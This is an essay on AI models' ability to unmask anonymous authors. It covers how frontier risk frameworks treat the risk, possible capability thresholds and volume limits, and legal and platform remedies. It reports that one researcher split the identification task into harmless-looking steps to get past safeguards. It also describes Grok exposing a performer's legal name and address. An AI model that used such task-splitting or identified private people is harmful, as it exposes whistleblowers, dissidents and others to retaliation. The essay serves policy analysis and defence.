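| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |

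None of these lists includes deanonymization, but companies revise them often. The OpenAI entry comes from the announcement of its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) wrote partly to comply with the EU code. The code also directs companies to look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a company could decide that mass identification is one of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, now covers its old safety levels in an appendix, and much of its main text is about risk reports and outside review.

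OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* gives a general reason for keeping its list short. It sets a high bar so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and leaves lesser harms to the company's other safeguards. A danger counts only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

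Deanonymization meets most of these criteria. Researchers have measured it, and it can't be undone. Whether it is new is debatable, since skilled investigators could always do it slowly. It falls short mainly on severity, because OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Exposing one nurse who reported unsafe conditions falls far below that threshold, but a government that identified tens of thousands of dissidents might cause harm on that scale. Severity therefore depends heavily on how many people someone can identify.

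According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues think developers should test models for intrusive investigation of ordinary people before releasing them, as developers already do for cyberattacks.

### Four possible measures

**Recall at a fixed precision.** A developer could fix precision at, for example, 90 percent and restrict a model once its recall passed an agreed figure. This would restrict models that can reliably expose many people, but recall depends heavily on whom the test includes.

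*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether models could name the writer of a single text with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 percent of 15,000 confidential reviews written for a machine-learning conference, far better than the earlier stylometry results on news articles. But a related model, Opus 5.5, named the writer of fewer than 2 percent of texts by people it reported no knowledge of. A single threshold could therefore be too low for academics and too high for everyone else, unless the developer tested these groups separately.

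A model's accuracy also depends on how much computing it uses. Fable 5.2's accuracy on comments by Reddit users it rated "a little familiar" rose from 8 percent at the lowest effort setting to 38 percent at the highest. A developer should test at the highest setting its customers can buy. It should also set a separate limit on wrong names, because a model that guesses indiscriminately would never reach 90 percent precision, so it could accuse many innocent people and still stay below the threshold.

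Developers could run such tests without unmasking anyone by using the methods of Lermen and colleagues, who tested on people with openly linked accounts and split other users' histories in two. Both methods probably make the task easier than identifying people who are really hiding, because their official and secret accounts may have little in common.

**Cost per identification** is total spending, including on failures, divided by the number of correct names. In the Hacker News test, each profile cost $1 to $4 and the agent identified about two-thirds of the users, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6. If only one account in ten had belonged to someone findable, each correct name would have cost $15 to $60.

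Cost tracks the loss of practical obscurity most closely. 爱范儿 estimates that a person would have charged about $2,200 to compile one of Paleka and colleagues' dossiers, compared with $100 for the agent. Developers could record costs during the tests they already run, without involving anyone else.

Cost is a poor measure of the harm to any one person, and it changes whenever a company changes its prices. A price cut could push a model over the threshold without making it any better at identifying people. That may be the right result, because a lower price lets people run more searches. The cost may also be much lower than the Hacker News figures when a model can already recognize someone's writing. Desai and colleagues paid $27 per 1,000 documents to have GPT-6.1 Sol classify each one as human-written or AI-written. If asking for the author's name costs about the same, each attempt costs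 less than three cents.

A developer could test whether its model can find an author among everyone online or among a short list of suspects. The open-web test measures the danger from strangers, but not from people who already know where to look. If an employer knows that one of 40 employees wrote an anonymous complaint, a model that fails the open-web test could still expose the author.

Open-web tests are hard to run safely because the model has to look up real people. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), a study of phone location data, offers a workable design. The researchers recruited people who consented, simulated movements around their real homes and workplaces, and used only public sources to identify them. They did not release the data, code or prompts. A test of authorship attribution could similarly have volunteers write posts under new pseudonyms. If the model chooses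 from a short list, the other candidates should also be volunteers, so that a wrong answer never names someone who did not agree to take part.

One measure of capability is how much better a model does than a skilled person with a search engine. This shows what the model adds to abilities people already have, which fits OpenAI's requirement that a danger be new. Paleka and colleagues' agent beat the private investigators when given its larger budget, and SecurityLab reports that 12 percent of the volunteers doubted a specialist could have compiled their dossier. Developers could repeat the comparison with consenting volunteers and investigators who agree to keep their findings confidential.

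Measuring only whether a model outperforms skilled investigators would miss the most important change, which is the lower cost. With its smaller budget, the agent only matched the investigators, so it added nothing by this measure, even though it cost about an eighteenth as much. Most users aren't skilled investigators, so a developer should also compare what amateurs can find with and without the model.

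The best main trigger is probably the cost of correctly identifying an author on the open web, at a fixed precision. A second test should measure how well the system picks the author from a short list, to protect people whose employer or government already has a list of suspects. The tests should also include tasks in which nobody asks for a name. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents sometimes linked anonymous people to real identities during harmless tasks, though they did so more often when asked.

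### Why volume may matter more than ability

At $1 to $4 a profile, using AI to investigate 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000. The private investigators in Paleka and colleagues' test cost $284 for about four hours' work. If they needed as long for each anonymous account, 10,000 accounts would cost $2.84 million and take one investigator 20 years. A person with a single target would save less than $300 by using AI, but a police force that could not justify spending millions to identify its online critics might easily find $40,000.

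If one owner in ten were findable and the agent made mistakes at the same rate as in the Hacker News test, the police would get about 670 correct names and 740 wrong ones from the 10,000 accounts. Checking all 1,410 names would cost far more than the search, and a careless force could skip the checks and bring everyone in for questioning.

Searching for many people at once can also improve the matches. In the Reddit experiment with split histories, Lermen and colleagues had a model rank proposed matches by plausibility, comparing them two at a time over 15 rounds. This increased recall at every level of precision they tested. The method works only with many targets, so it would help a government searching for thousands of people but not a reporter investigating one.

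A limit on volume would take away that advantage and make users choose whom to investigate. Suppose a customer could ask a model to help name at most 20 authors a month. That would have covered the network of 13 accounts in Byline Times's Habibi investigation, but a police force would need more than 40 years to get through 10,000 accounts. A limit on ability would stop the small investigation as well as the mass search.

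The limit should count each person the user tries to name, even if the attempt fails. It shouldn't count accounts that the model only groups into a network, because a single operation can have more than a thousand of them.

Customers could get around the volume limit by opening several accounts or dividing the work among several companies. The limit also would not prevent harm from a single identification. CyberScoop describes an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012 when Grok revealed her legal name and address. She said other AI scrapers had since spread her private information across the internet.

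### If other tools will help anyway

The usual argument against restrictions is that people can get the same help elsewhere. If one chatbot refuses, they can try another or download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Lermen and colleagues built their system from publicly available models and standard interfaces, and think any moderately sophisticated group could do the same. Refusals may also prevent little at the moment, since Desai and colleagues found that models rarely declined to name an author.

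One reply is that small obstacles still stop casual users like the neighbour with a grudge. Lermen and colleagues seem to accept this. They defended publishing their findings by arguing that the ability was already widely available, but withheld their code because releasing it would make attacks trivial. They also expect that, without countermeasures, future models will make such attacks possible for almost everyone who wants to carry them out, so these obstacles may only be temporary.

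Another reply is that companies can keep records of how people use their models. OpenAI was able to ban the user who asked who funded an X account critical of Beijing because the request went through its own service. If the user had run an open-weight model at home, nobody would have had a record of the request. This is a good reason for companies to keep logs, but it is also a problem for supporters of complete refusal, because people a company turns away may move to tools that leave no record.

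The last reply is that a company that knowingly helps a stalker is still responsible, even if a rival would have done the same. I think that's right, but it doesn't show that refusing will leave fewer people exposed. A company is also responsible for turning away a reporter with a good reason to ask, though the reporter loses less from a refusal if other tools really are so easy to find.

### What the researchers propose

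Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms restrict bulk downloads, detect automated scraping and limit how fast outsiders can collect users' data. These measures would also hinder people who use open-weight models, because a model can't search posts that its user can't collect. But the measures would make it harder for outside researchers to find influence operations, and platforms have already cut back those researchers' access to data.

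Lermen and colleagues also suggest that before releasing a dataset, organisations check whether AI agents could identify the people in it, since they can't withdraw it afterwards. Individual users can do less. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old posts doesn't remove them from existing models, and found that having AI rewrite a text only partly hides its author.

AI companies could monitor their models for misuse and train them to refuse deanonymization requests. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this because their system divides the work into steps that look harmless, such as summarising a profile or ranking candidates. Li had earlier split up the task in this way deliberately to get past safeguards, and identified six scientists from the interviews Anthropic had published. Lermen and colleagues identified nine without needing to do so.

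Their pessimism applies more to single requests than to bulk searches. A company may not recognise one harmless-looking summary as part of an attack, but it could notice a customer summarising thousands of strangers' posts and comparing them with LinkedIn profiles. But recruiters and advertisers do similar things, so the company would have to investigate before blocking anyone.

In their December 2026 paper, Paleka and colleagues call for legal limits. They write that without such limits, AI gives governments and others "unprecedented power over the speech and privacy of individuals". In the final questionnaire, 42 percent of their volunteers thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people and 14 percent thought they should usually help, according to 爱范儿. The 爱范儿 article suggests extending the law to the mass automated collection and analysis of public information.

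Unlike a company's policy, a law could cover every AI provider in a country and require the government's own officials to get a warrant before using AI to identify a critic. It would do little about foreign governments and would be difficult to enforce against foreign companies. In 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million for building a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

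### Three illustrative rules

The rules below illustrate how a developer could connect a threshold to a level of attribution. The numbers are only examples.

A developer could stop its model from naming private individuals for unverified users once the model can find authors on the open web with 90 percent precision for less than $10 per correct name. The model would still identify organisations. The main objection is that the result depends on who chooses the test cases, so an outside evaluator would have to choose them. The agent in the Hacker News experiment would already meet this threshold, but a developer that tested the same agent on people who reveal little about themselves could report a much higher cost and avoid the rule for years.

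Once the model's cost per correct name fell below a tenth of what a human investigator would charge, a volume rule could bar each customer from using the model to try to name more than 20 people a month. Everyone could still use it to link accounts in a network and identify the organisation behind them. The strongest objection is that a stalker needs only one name, so a volume rule would have to work alongside limits on who can ask for a name.

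A short-list rule could apply once the model can pick the right author from 50 possible authors with 90 percent precision. The model would then refuse to compare an anonymous text with the writing of private individuals, whoever asked, but could still do so for politicians and candidates for office. This would protect the nurse from a hospital that wanted to check her complaint against its staff's emails. But it would also stop a reporter from testing a suspicion before publishing it, even though comparing the text with the writing of other possible authors might clear an innocent person. In the search for who wrote QAnon's posts, the rule would have allowed a comparison with Ron Watkins, who was running for Congress, but probably not with Paul Furber. Without Furber's writing, the researchers could not have seen that the style of the posts seemed to shift from one man's to the other's.
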